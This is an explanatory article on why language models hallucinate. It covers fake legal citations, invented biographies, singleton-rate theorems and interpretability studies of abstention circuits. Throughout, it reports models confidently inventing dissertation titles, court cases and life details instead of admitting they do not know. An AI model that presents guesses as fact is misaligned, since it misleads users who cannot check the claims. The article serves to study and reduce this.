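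The number of such decisions has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the database's total at about 712 in December 2025, with around 90% from that year. Vaquill (2026) reports that the database listed 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. Law360 Canada (2026) counted 7 Canadian decisions that flagged fictitious citations in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026. Those 111 decisions involved at least 211 non-existent cases.

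These are counts of court decisions, not hallucinations. Charlotin says the database doesn't cover all fake citations, and it includes a few decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. More lawyers and litigants now use AI, and judges and opponents probably check citations more often, so the numbers can rise even if each new model invents fewer cases. Filings can also contain errors that are harder to detect than a non-existent case. Pfefferkorn, who has written about the database at Stanford, notes that its categories include false quotations from real cases and misrepresentations of what those cases decided.

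References in scientific papers have a similar structure, with authors, a title, a journal and a year. The dissertation titles that language models invented for Kalai would look normal in a bibliography.

### An invented life

Biographies of little-known people contain many such slots. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) asked models for a biography of its author, the software researcher Martin Monperrus, who checked the results against his own life. Of the 33 models it lists, tested between April 2025 and February 2026, 13 made no errors and the worst made at least ten.

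| Detail | Truth | Some of the invented versions |
|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 1981 | 1978 |
| Doctorate | University of Rennes 1, 2008 | Lille or Bordeaux; 2007 or 2009 |
| Dissertation topic | Model-driven software engineering | Genetic algorithms; debugging |
| Supervisor | Jean-Marc Jézéquel | Mireille Ducassé |
| Postdoctoral position | TU Darmstadt | McGill; Gothenburg |

As with Kalai's dissertation, the errors stay close to the truth. The wrong doctoral universities are French, and the wrong years are next to the right one. Several models gave him research groups that don't exist, with acronyms, such as the "Automated Software Engineering Laboratory". Others credited him with software that other people had written. His former students wrote one of these tools, RepairThemAll, so the connection was real but misstated. Grok 4 added awards and an interest in photography.

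Newer models did not always do better. GPT-4o mini made no errors in April 2025, while Gemini 3 Pro made four in November and Kimi K2 made eight in February 2026. But the results are better evidence of what models invent than of which model invents least, because the test used one person and one reply per model, and the replies varied in length. The longest was about eight times as long as the shortest, and a short biography has fewer places for an error. The shortest came from GPT-5 nano, one of the models that made no errors.

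### Why the errors are hard to notice

The same process produces true and false details, so they usually come in the same tone. Pandey and colleagues tested whether a classifier could tell them apart using features that a user can see. They collected 3,019 confident short answers from Apple's model, 858 right and 2,161 wrong, and trained the classifier on 15 such features, including length, readability, hedging words and the model's stated confidence.

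The classifier did barely better than chance. Given one right and one wrong answer, it would rate the right one higher about 55% of the time. Stated confidence was almost useless, because the model reported an average of 98.8 out of 100 on factual questions. For Ministral 3B, another small model, the classifier reached 64%, so some models' errors are easier to spot. The experiment did not test human readers, who can also judge what an answer says. Someone who knows the subject may notice an impossible date or an unfamiliar name, but people often ask chatbots about things they don't know.

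Correct vocabulary makes a made-up answer harder to recognize. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026), a non-expert wrote wrong answers from memory to questions in several fields. In one answer, about an American retirement account, the writer invented a 15% tax on withdrawals and compulsory payments from the age of 65. Every term came from financial regulation, so a reader who knows the vocabulary but not the rules would struggle to spot the errors. Marín argues that software which compares texts by their general meaning will also miss such errors, because "Sydney" and "Canberra" are about equally close to a question about Australia's capital.

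The true details in an answer can also make the false ones more believable. Someone who checks ChatGPT's answer about Kalai's dissertation will find that he earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, and may then accept the title without checking it. In a legal filing, a real court and a plausible year can make a nonexistent case more believable.

Asking the same question several times can expose some made-up answers, as it did with the three birthdays given for Kalai. Pandey and colleagues had software draw several answers to each question and withhold a reply when the answers conflicted. Confident made-up answers fell from 75% to 3%, and the share of correct answers among those the software still gave rose from 43% to 83%. This method requires more computation, leaves more questions unanswered, and can't catch an error that the model repeats every time.

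## Why learning from text leads to plausible falsehoods

A base model would produce false statements even if everything in its training text were true. Pretraining trains a model to produce text that resembles its corpus, and real text regularly contains facts that appear in no earlier text. A model that imitates such text closely will make new factual claims about as often, but without the information needed to get them right. Kalai and Vempala turned this idea into a theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), and Kalai and colleagues generalised it in 2025.

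### Estimating how much is missing

Suppose someone draws 1,000 statements at random from all the statements people write about birthdays. Several are about Einstein, but 200 are about people who appear nowhere else in the sample. How likely is the next statement to be about someone new? Alan Turing devised a simple estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953:

probability of something new ≈ (items seen exactly once) / (number of draws)

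Here it gives 200/1,000, or 20%. A statement taken out of the sample would be new to someone who had read the other 999 only if its subject appears once in the sample, which is true of 200 of the 1,000 statements. The next statement drawn has almost the same chance of being new.

The estimate works for any distribution, provided the draws are independent. With N draws, there is a 99% chance that the estimate is within 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln 400 / N) of the true probability. This margin is 19 percentage points for 1,000 draws and 0.6 points for a million.

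When applied to training text, this estimate is called the *singleton rate*. Its denominator is the number of statements, not the number of people. Suppose a sample has 1,000 statements, of which 200 are about people who appear only once and 800 are about 50 famous people. Then 200 of the 250 people (80%) appear only once, but the singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%.

### From missing facts to false ones

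Kalai and Vempala give the example of a post about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is making a good prediction. But if a system uses the same statistics to write whole posts of this kind, nearly all of them will describe meals that never happened.

The theorem assumes an idealised world in which each document states at most one fact, the training text contains no errors, false statements far outnumber true ones, and the text gives no clue about which unseen statements are true.

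The theorem depends on *calibration*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. For a model that generates statements, let p(y) be the probability that real text states y, and g(y) the probability that the model does. Group together all the statements to which the model gives the same probability. The model is calibrated if, for every statement y in every group B,

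g(y) = p(B) / |B|

where p(B) is the total probability of the group in real text and |B| is the number of statements in it. The model's probability therefore has to match the average for the group, but the model doesn't need to know which members of the group are true. Suppose one document in a million states a certain person's birthday, and a model knows this but not the date. It can divide the one-in-a-million probability equally among the 365 possible statements. The model is then calibrated, although 364 of the 365 statements are false.

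Miscalibration is the largest difference between g and these group averages over any set of statements, and it ranges from 0 to 1. If r is the ratio of true statements to false ones and n is the number of training documents, then with a probability of at least 1 − γ,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 3r/γ − √(6 ln(6/γ) / n)

A calibrated model gives statements absent from its training data about as much total probability as they have in real text. The singleton rate, which is the share of statements that appear exactly once in the training data, estimates that amount. Since the model can't distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods. If half of all posts about lunches in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated model should hallucinate in about half of the lunch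 posts it writes.

The bound is much weaker for birthdays than for lunches. At 99% confidence, its third term is 300r, which is negligible for lunches because they have an enormous number of false versions. For birthdays, r is 1/364, so the term is 0.82 and the bound would guarantee nothing at a singleton rate of 20%.

### Generating and judging

The 2025 theorem is much tighter for birthdays and also covers errors unrelated to missing facts. Kalai and colleagues first divide all plausible strings into valid strings, V, and errors, E. V includes true statements and "I don't know", while E contains the plausible falsehoods. All the training text comes from V. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that it generates a string from E.

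They then define a yes-or-no task called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test strings are valid ones drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors drawn from E with equal probability. The task is to label each string as valid or not. Any language model can do this if it labels a string valid whenever it gives that string a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Let err_iiv be the share of strings it labels wrongly. Guessing at random would give 1/2. The theorem is

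err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid strings divided by the number of errors, so it is small when errors far outnumber valid strings. The last term, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration. If A is the set of strings that the model labels valid, then δ = |g(A) − p(A)|, the difference between how often the model generates strings from A and how often they occur in real text.

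The factor of 2 comes from the two ways in which the model can mislabel a string:

- It can label an error as valid. Each error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates this one with a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.
- It can label a valid string as an error. Suppose such strings make up 20% of real text, and therefore 10% of the test. If δ is zero, the model must also generate strings from below the threshold 20% of the time. The valid strings there can account for at most |V|/|E| of that, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors.

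Some models never make an error, and the theorem must hold for them too. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, consider a model that always answers "I don't know". It labels nearly all other valid strings as errors, so 2·err_iiv is close to 1. But real text rarely consists of "I don't know", so δ is also close to 1, and the bound is about zero.

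A model that only reproduces its training text also avoids errors by imitating real text poorly. If 20% of real statements are missing from its training text, it mislabels 10% of the test strings. All of its output is in A, but only 80% of real text is, so δ is 20% and again cancels the first term.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Pretraining penalises poor imitations. Suppose a model's probabilities for all the strings in A are multiplied by 1 + α, and all its probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one. The average penalty, or loss, becomes

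loss(α) = loss(0) + log(1 + α·g(A)) − p(A)·log(1 + α)

At α = 0, the slope of this curve is g(A) − p(A), and its size is δ. If the model generates strings from A 30% of the time but they make up 40% of real text, the slope is −0.10, so raising their probabilities slightly would lower the loss. Training keeps making such improvements, so a model flexible enough to make this adjustment should end up with δ near zero.

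A small δ doesn't require much knowledge. A model that gives every plausible string the same probability has a δ of zero. The theorem therefore applies to both good and bad models, as long as training has removed this simple kind of mismatch.

Kalai and colleagues also cite GPT-4, whose base model gave probabilities on multiple-choice questions that closely matched how often its answers were right. The match was worse after reinforcement learning. This supports the general idea that pretraining produces calibrated models, but the comparison measures confidence in four given options, which is not the same as δ.

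### Birthdays as a worked example

A question about one person's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". If the training text never gave the date, the model's labels for that person are on average no better than chance. If it did, an ideal learner would label every answer correctly.

Kalai and colleagues combine these cases using the singleton rate, which here leaves out any "I don't know" answers in the text. With N training examples, there is at least a 99% chance that

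err ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If 20% of birthday statements are singletons, a base model should therefore hallucinate on about 20% of birthday questions or more. The guarantee approaches that figure only when there are many examples:

| Training examples about birthdays | Minimum error rate, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% |

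They also prove that a calibrated learner can do almost this well. With 100 million examples, its error rate need not exceed 20.1%. The singleton rate is close to the lowest error rate that a calibrated model can achieve on facts of this kind.

The ideal learner remembers every birthday it has seen, even those mentioned only once, and errs only on people whose birthdays never appeared. The number of birthdays mentioned once is just a way to estimate how many such people there are. A real model forgets much of what it sees only once, so its error rate should be higher. The 20% figure also depends on people asking about birthdays in the same proportions as the text mentions them. A user who asks mainly about obscure people would get more wrong answers.

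### Why clean data is not enough

Correcting the myths and mistakes in the training text would stop a model from learning them, but it would not add birthdays that nobody wrote down. The theorems assume text without errors, and errors can only lead a model to produce more falsehoods.

Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the bound, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the 2025 paper. The likely reason is that people write "I don't know" when they themselves lack a fact. An obituary writer states a date of birth because the family supplied it, so a model that imitates obituaries learns to give a date whether or not it has learned that person's date.

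Models make fewer errors about facts that their training text repeats often. They rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because the text mentions nearly all of them many times. Invented scientific references are among the best-known hallucinations, although by the same reasoning they should be rare. Authors list their papers on personal websites, and indexes and later articles repeat the titles, so few references should appear only once in that text.

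Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause here is a poor model. The Is-It-Valid theorem covers this case too, because it applies whatever causes the wrong labels. Their example of a poor model is the trigram model, an old type of language model that predicts each word from only the previous two. Whether the prompt is "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", the model uses only "out of", so it can't distinguish when "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. It will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on. Letter counting is similar, in that DeepSeek-R1, which spells a word out before answering, counts letters reliably, while DeepSeek-V3 does not.

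The singleton rate explains only some hallucinations. It doesn't account for errors about facts that appear often in the training data but that the model failed to store, or stored and can't recall. In the best models, failed recall seems to be the main problem with encyclopedia facts. The general theorem covers both kinds of error, but predicting how many there will be requires a separate measurement of err_iiv.

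### Testing the singleton rate

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested these predictions by changing how often each fact appears in the training data. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. The data were film records from IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Each model trained on 10,000 records and then generated 10,000 of its own.

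As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose roughly linearly from about 0% to 50%. A perfectly calibrated model should have reached nearly 100%. The lower figure is compatible with the theorem only if the models were badly miscalibrated at high singleton rates, and Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose with the singleton rate.

They then fine-tuned four small pretrained models, two from the T5 family and two from GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. Singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and again the models hallucinated less when fewer facts were singletons. To test the effect of miscalibration separately, they kept the singleton rate at about 28% and trained the smallest T5 model on 5% of the examples ten times as often toward the end of training. Miscalibration rose, and hallucination fell by about 40%.

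The theorem allows this, because a more miscalibrated model has a lower minimum error rate. But miscalibration doesn't reliably reduce errors. In the GPT-2 models, the same late repetition increased hallucination, while repetition early in training reduced it by 8–10%. The measure also counts false statements only in text that a model generates freely, so a model can improve its score by repeating a few well-learned facts. Miao and Kearns warn that their method may have this effect.

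These experiments support the link between singletons and hallucination, but they involve small models and fine-tuning, not pretraining on web text. Zucchet and colleagues came closer to pretraining by training a model from scratch on invented biographies.

### When new statements are sometimes true

A model that could say only what is in its training text would be of little use in science. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) asked whether singletons also help models make correct new statements. They fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, on data with singleton rates from 0% to 100%, but did not trace individual statements to their sources.

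In one task, a model had to propose a material's chemical formula from its properties, its elements and a partial description of its crystal structure. The materials used for training came from a November 2024 version of a public database, and those used for testing first appeared in the September 2025 version. A proposal counted as a discovery if it matched the recorded formula exactly.

With 16 attempts per material, gpt-oss-20b found 21.3% of the formulas after training with no singletons, 22.5% at a singleton rate of 50%, and 27.8% at 100%. Discoveries also increased in the other model and in a second task involving changes to DNA sequences. The effect remained with the variety of the training data held constant. But when gpt-oss-20b trained on the same materials data three or five times, its calibration worsened at high singleton rates and the effect disappeared.

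Discoveries and hallucinations are linked because both are statements that the model has not seen. If t is the average probability that a new statement by the model is true, then on average

discoveries / hallucinations = t / (1 − t)

For a birthday, t is 1/365, so a model makes 364 wrong guesses for every right one. In a subject with enough structure that t is 1/2, it makes one discovery for each hallucination. When the team tested gpt-oss-20b on unseen materials from the same 2024 version of the database, a higher singleton rate did increase both discoveries and hallucinations. But on the 2025 materials, hallucinations fell as discoveries rose, because almost everything the model proposed there was already new, so additional right answers had to replace wrong ones.

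The experiment is not an exact test of the theorem. It counted a combination of elements with only one training example as a singleton, which is a looser unit than a single statement. It also marked a formula wrong if it differed from the recorded one, even if it met the request. Still, the results show that Kalai and Vempala's assumption about unseen statements fails in chemistry, where known materials give clues about unknown ones. Their bound applies to facts like birthdays, which have no such clues.

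### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and Vempala's title suggests that hallucination is unavoidable, but they explicitly reject that reading. Their result applies to calibrated models, and post-training can make a model less calibrated. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether giving up calibration is enough to prevent hallucination. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement outside its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and collecting more text does not remove the problem.

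All unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so a model gains nothing by preferring some of them to others. Miscalibration reduces hallucination only if it moves probability from unseen statements to ones the model has seen, or to an abstention. In this framework, a "fact" is anything the source of the training text might state. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement that could never appear there would count as a hallucination.

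In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli use the theory of computation to argue that no computable model can be right about everything. Given any list of such models, each paired with a different question, we can define the right answer to each question as something other than the paired model's answer. Every model on the list then gets at least one question wrong.

Kalai and colleagues respond by describing a system that never hallucinates. It has a database of questions and answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and a calculator for sums like 3 + 8. It answers "I don't know" to everything else.

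The two sides disagree mainly about definitions. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli count any departure from the right answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". Their proof shows that no system can answer every possible question correctly, but it doesn't show how often people would ask the questions that a given model gets wrong. If a hallucination has to be a false statement presented as fact, the other side is right that a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

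However, the questions the database system can answer are fixed in advance, whereas a chatbot has to work out whether it can answer each new question. When Kalai and colleagues asked in November 2025 what PGGB stands for, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek each gave a different wrong answer, including "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and "Perfect Guard Group Buy". One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. All three models had been through post-training, so the theorems about base models do not imply that they had to guess.

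### Breadth and validity

A model can avoid false statements by saying less, and theorists have studied how much it must leave unsaid. In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe a game in which a generator sees more and more strings from an unknown language but never learns which of its own strings are wrong. A "language" here is any set of valid strings, such as a set of true statements. The generator wins if, from some point on, every new string it produces is valid.

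Earlier work had shown that such examples are often not enough to identify the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generating valid strings is nevertheless possible, because a generator can restrict its output to a safe part of the language. Suppose the language is the set of multiples of some unknown number, and the examples are 12, 24 and 36. The number could be 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12. A generator that produces only multiples of 12 will always be right, but it may miss most of the language. If it also produces other multiples of 6, it may cover more of the language, but some of its output may be wrong.

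In this simple case, later examples eventually settle the matter. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) that for many collections of languages, no number of examples is enough. As Kalai and colleagues summarise the result, for such collections any model that goes beyond its training data must either produce invalid strings or fail to cover the full range of valid ones, which is called *mode collapse*. A model that recites its training text or always says "I don't know" is an extreme case of mode collapse.

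It is less clear how much breadth a model gains by accepting more errors. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that the answer depends on the language. For every hallucination rate, there is a collection of languages that a generator can handle at that rate but not at any lower one, and a similar result holds for combinations of hallucination rate and breadth. The paper leaves open when a higher hallucination rate allows more breadth.

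These proofs concern generators that learn only from valid examples, as an ideal base model does. In post-training, people and automatic graders also mark some of a model's answers as wrong, which gives it information these generators never receive. The proofs therefore don't rule out a chatbot that covers a wide range of facts and still declines to answer when it doesn't know the answer.

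## How a model settles between answering and saying it does not know

To decline only the questions it can't answer, a model needs an internal signal that separates those questions from the rest. Researchers have found such signals in many models, often in the vectors that a model computes before it generates its first token. Yet the same models often make up answers even when the signal is present.

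### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) searched for such a signal in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They had the models complete sentences about basketball players, films, cities and songs, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

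They then examined the vector at the last token of each name with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates a model's vector as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands:

x ≈ b + Σⱼ aⱼdⱼ

Here x is the vector, b is a constant, each dⱼ is a fixed direction, and aⱼ is the strength of that direction. In any one case, most of the strengths are zero. Researchers call the directions features because many of them respond to something people can recognise.

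For each feature, the team compared the shares of known and unknown names that activated it. Features in the middle layers separated the two groups best, and some separated them for all four kinds of entity. One activated on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the altered titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

To test whether these features affect behaviour, the team strengthened each one by adding a large multiple of its direction to the vectors of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, then asked the model 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost all of them. Removing that feature's direction from the model's parameters made it decline far less often. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced abstentions only slightly overall, but it could produce a hallucination. The model normally replied that it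 had no access to such details when asked when Wilson Brown, an invented player, was born. With the known-name feature strengthened, it described him as a baseball player born on 1 August 1994.

The sparse autoencoders learned their features from the base model, which had not been trained to decline questions. Ferrando and colleagues therefore suggest that post-training reuses a signal that pretraining already produced. Their labels for known and unknown entities are imperfect, since a model can guess an attribute of an entity it doesn't know, or fail to recall the chosen attributes of one it does know.

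### Declining by default

In March 2025, researchers traced similar features in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they gave it the start of a sentence about which sport Michael Batkin plays, without chat formatting, it completed the sentence with "pickleball". Batkin is an invented name, so the model was guessing, much as a base model would. When a user asked the same question in a chat, the model apologised and said it could find no record of such a person.

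The chat format itself seems to cause much of this difference. In this model, almost any chat prompt activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model abstains by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. A familiar name activates features for known people and known answers, which inhibit the group. When asked about Michael Jordan's sport, for example, the model replies "basketball".

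The researchers tested this account by changing the features. When they activated the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes produced words suggesting uncertainty.

This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. The known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined the Karpathy question too. The invented titles for Kalai's dissertation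 may have a similar cause, because the models that produced them evidently linked his name to machine learning.

The evidence from Claude comes from a handful of prompts, and some of it doesn't fit the explanation. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline to answer the question about Jordan. The researchers also had to push features far beyond their usual values to get interesting effects.

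### Does the model normally use these features?

Changing a feature by an extreme amount can alter a model's behaviour even if the model hardly uses that feature normally. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, checked this for the features that Ferrando and colleagues had found. With the original method, strengthening the unknown-name feature raised abstention on 400 questions about unknown entities from 33% to 79%, which confirms the earlier result.

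They then changed the feature only at the last token of the name. Setting it near the top of its natural range raised abstention by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Setting it far higher, to the value the original method reaches, raised abstention by 12 points. The original method also changed the feature at later tokens of the prompt, which probably explains why its effect was larger still.

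Another test paired 148 known entities with unknown ones. The model declined questions about the unknown entities 27.7 percentage points more often than questions about the known ones. Copying the unknown-name feature's value from an unknown entity to its known partner reproduced only 12% of this gap, and copying the known entity's value to the unknown one removed 7%. Neither effect was clearly different from zero.

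The information the model uses seems to be in the vector as a whole. The model was 11.2 points more accurate when a question used an entity's common name, such as the video game "Battlefield Play4Free", than when it used a rare one, such as "BFP4F". Copying the entire vector from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt recovered 10.6 of those points, while copying only the known-name feature recovered none.

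Che and Li also tried a broader direction, the average difference between the vectors of known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the direction's value into known-entity prompts reproduced 89% of the gap in abstention, but removing it from unknown-entity prompts eliminated only 7%. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 27% and 61%. Other parts of Llama's network may carry the same information, which would explain why removing it in one place makes little difference. Models clearly represent whether a name is familiar, but it is much less certain that any single feature determines whether they answer.

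### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, started from the output instead. The team divided the vocabulary into tokens that begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Unsure" or "Don't know", and all the others. From the scores just before the model generates its first token, they defined the margin as

Δ = (score of the best answering token) − (score of the best abstaining token)

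A margin of zero or more means the model leans towards answering, and a negative margin means it leans towards abstaining. The sign of the margin matched what the model did in its full reply in 97.6% of cases.

The team computed this margin for ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on three question sets that each mixed answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable questions either had no definitive answer, came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, or required several documents, one of which was missing. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, the margin was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time, so the models' internal vectors must contain information about which questions are unanswerable. Even so, the margin favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

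To find out which parts of the network produce the margin, Nguyen and colleagues used the fact that a model's final vector is a sum of contributions from all its attention heads and feed-forward layers. The margin is therefore approximately a sum too:

Δ = constant + Σₖ vₖ

where vₖ is the contribution of component k. They attached an adjustable gate to each component, which could shrink its output to nothing or leave it unchanged. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they continued the training twice, once with pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close every gate. Most gates followed the pressure. The components whose gates resisted make up the circuit, a median of 5.2% of all components and between 2.0% and 11.8% in individual models. About a quarter of them are feed-forward layers, and the rest are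 attention heads.

The components that the team labels as promoting an answer are generally in earlier layers than those it labels as promoting abstention. For about the first 80% of the network's depth, the running total moves towards answering, even on questions that the model ends up declining. On those questions, the total then drops sharply. When the model wrongly answers, the total keeps rising until about 90% of the depth, then drops too little for the model to decline.

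Making the abstention components up to three times as strong reduced false commitments (answers to unanswerable questions) from 29.6% to 19.7%. But it also increased needless abstentions (declining questions the models should have answered) from 32.0% to 41.5%. Many false commitments remained even when these components were 1,000 times as strong. Making the answering components ten times as strong nearly eliminated needless abstentions.

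Switching off the answering components mostly made the model answer more, although on this account it should abstain more. It turned 31.7% of abstentions into answers and only 3.4% of answers into abstentions. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components also maintain the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions. Components are labelled by how their contributions differ between the two kinds of question, so "promoting an answer" describes only part of what these components do.

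### A small policy trained on the circuit

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small network to predict from the circuit's contributions whether a question is answerable. It was right on 81.4% of questions, compared with 69.2% for the model's own margin, a gain of 12.2 points. Networks that used the same number of components from outside the circuit did no better than the margin on average. The first network's gain was smaller, 6.9 points, on two sets of questions not used in training.

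Most of the improvement came from answering more questions, with needless abstentions falling from 32.0% to 12.7%. If half the questions were unanswerable, as the other figures imply, false commitments fell only from about 30% to 25%. A stricter threshold would presumably have reduced them further but increased abstentions. The result therefore shows that the circuit contains information the model's output doesn't fully use, but the policy reduced made-up answers much less than the headline gain suggests.

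### Models with other defaults

Not all models abstain by default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, which answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147. All 147 concerned events after the supposed end of its training data. The model never declined a question about an obscure earlier fact, although it got two thirds of those wrong. It apparently declined because the question contained a recent date, not because it lacked the fact.

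Kazei found several sparse autoencoder features that accompany abstention, including one for its usual opening words, but none that marks a made-up answer. Kazei concludes that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default, whereas others have reported that Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku decline by default. Llama 3.2 3B is closer to those two models. It declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it did not answer correctly.

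Kazei also pushed Qwen's final-layer vectors towards abstention just before the first token. On questions the model had answered wrongly, a strong push made 97% of replies open with words such as "As of", but only 30% ended as real abstentions, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to begin with those words worked about as well. A push in the opposite direction turned 77% of abstentions into wrong answers, while 93% of correct answers stayed correct. The push therefore changes how a reply opens without adding or removing the fact. These percentages come from groups of only 30 questions.

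Li and Shi saw a similar divide when they asked 36 models about people and projects. Some models often replied "unknown", especially about obscure names, while others never did and wrote confident biographies of people they had no correct information about.

### Graded familiarity

Familiarity can also be a matter of degree. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested twelve models on 1,200 real Polish people and cities and 240 invented ones. For each model, Brzezinka trained a probe to tell well-known names from invented ones. The probe is a simple classifier that reads an internal vector at the last token of the question. Brzezinka then compared the probe's scores with each real entity's page views on Polish Wikipedia. The table shows results for the largest model in each of the four families.

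| Model | Real name scored above invented one | Correlation with page views | Abstentions in 1,600 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 93% | 0.57 | 0 |
| PLLuM 12B | 90% | 0.28 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 87% | 0.09 | 779 |
| Qwen3 14B | 86% | 0.11 | 0 |

Bielik and PLLuM, which were trained on large amounts of Polish text, have an internal signal that distinguishes famous Polish names from obscure ones better than Gemma's does, but they never abstained in this test. A classifier that saw only the letters of each name reached 79%, so part of every probe's success may come from how natural a name looks.

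Whether Gemma declined a question depended on more than how familiar the name was. It declined 52–64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of questions about real cities. Brzezinka thinks this reflects a general caution about biographies in addition to the familiarity signal.

Changing that signal still had a large effect in Gemma. Pushing the vectors for well-known athletes towards "unfamiliar" raised abstention from 24% to 100%. Pushing those for obscure and fictional athletes towards "familiar" lowered abstention from 73% to zero, and the model then fluently invented biographies. The intervention acted on every token of the reply, and Brzezinka estimated the direction from the same athletes used in the test. Like the original Gemma 2 experiments, this one shows that the signal can control abstention, but not that it normally does.

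### Recognition without refusal

Some questions have no answer because they break a formal rule. For example, the cotangent of −540° is undefined, and the Python expression (1).startswith("1") causes an error because it applies a text operation to a number. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) tested 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on questions like these. Some models answered 0 to the first question and "True" to the second.

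The models' vectors nevertheless separated impossible questions from answerable ones. When Du and Hu scored one question of each kind along a single direction, the impossible one scored higher 94% of the time on average. This direction was almost at right angles to the one that makes models refuse harmful requests, with an average similarity of 0.087 on a scale from 0 (right angles) to 1 (same direction). Models may therefore answer impossible questions because the mechanism that developers train for refusing harmful requests does not respond to the signal for impossibility. Base models had both the signal and its separation from the refusal direction, so post-training did not create either.

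Pushing Mistral 7B's vectors along the impossibility direction made it treat more answerable mathematics and programming questions as invalid, and pushing the other way had the opposite effect. The share of replies that changed was 33 to 44 percentage points higher with the best settings than with random pushes. The effect was weaker on factual questions about a passage that omits the answer. Du and Hu warn against grouping impossible questions, questions with too little evidence and questions with false premises into one category, because a mechanism that works for one may not work for the others.

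Questions about invented places also suggest that detecting that something doesn't exist is not enough to make a model say so. According to *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a direction that perfectly separates invented entities from real ones makes refusal words slightly less likely. When asked for the capital of "Norlandia", the model gave about 99% probability to "Nor", a piece of the invented name, and removing the detection signal barely changed this. Gemini 3.6 Flash behaved similarly with the invented terms in PhantomBench.

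### Familiarity is not knowledge of the fact

A signal that a name is familiar can't show whether the model knows a particular fact about it. In Li's probes, models were much more often correct when naming well-documented institutions than when giving their founding years. The name is equally familiar in both questions, so a system that abstains only on unfamiliar names would miss this difference.

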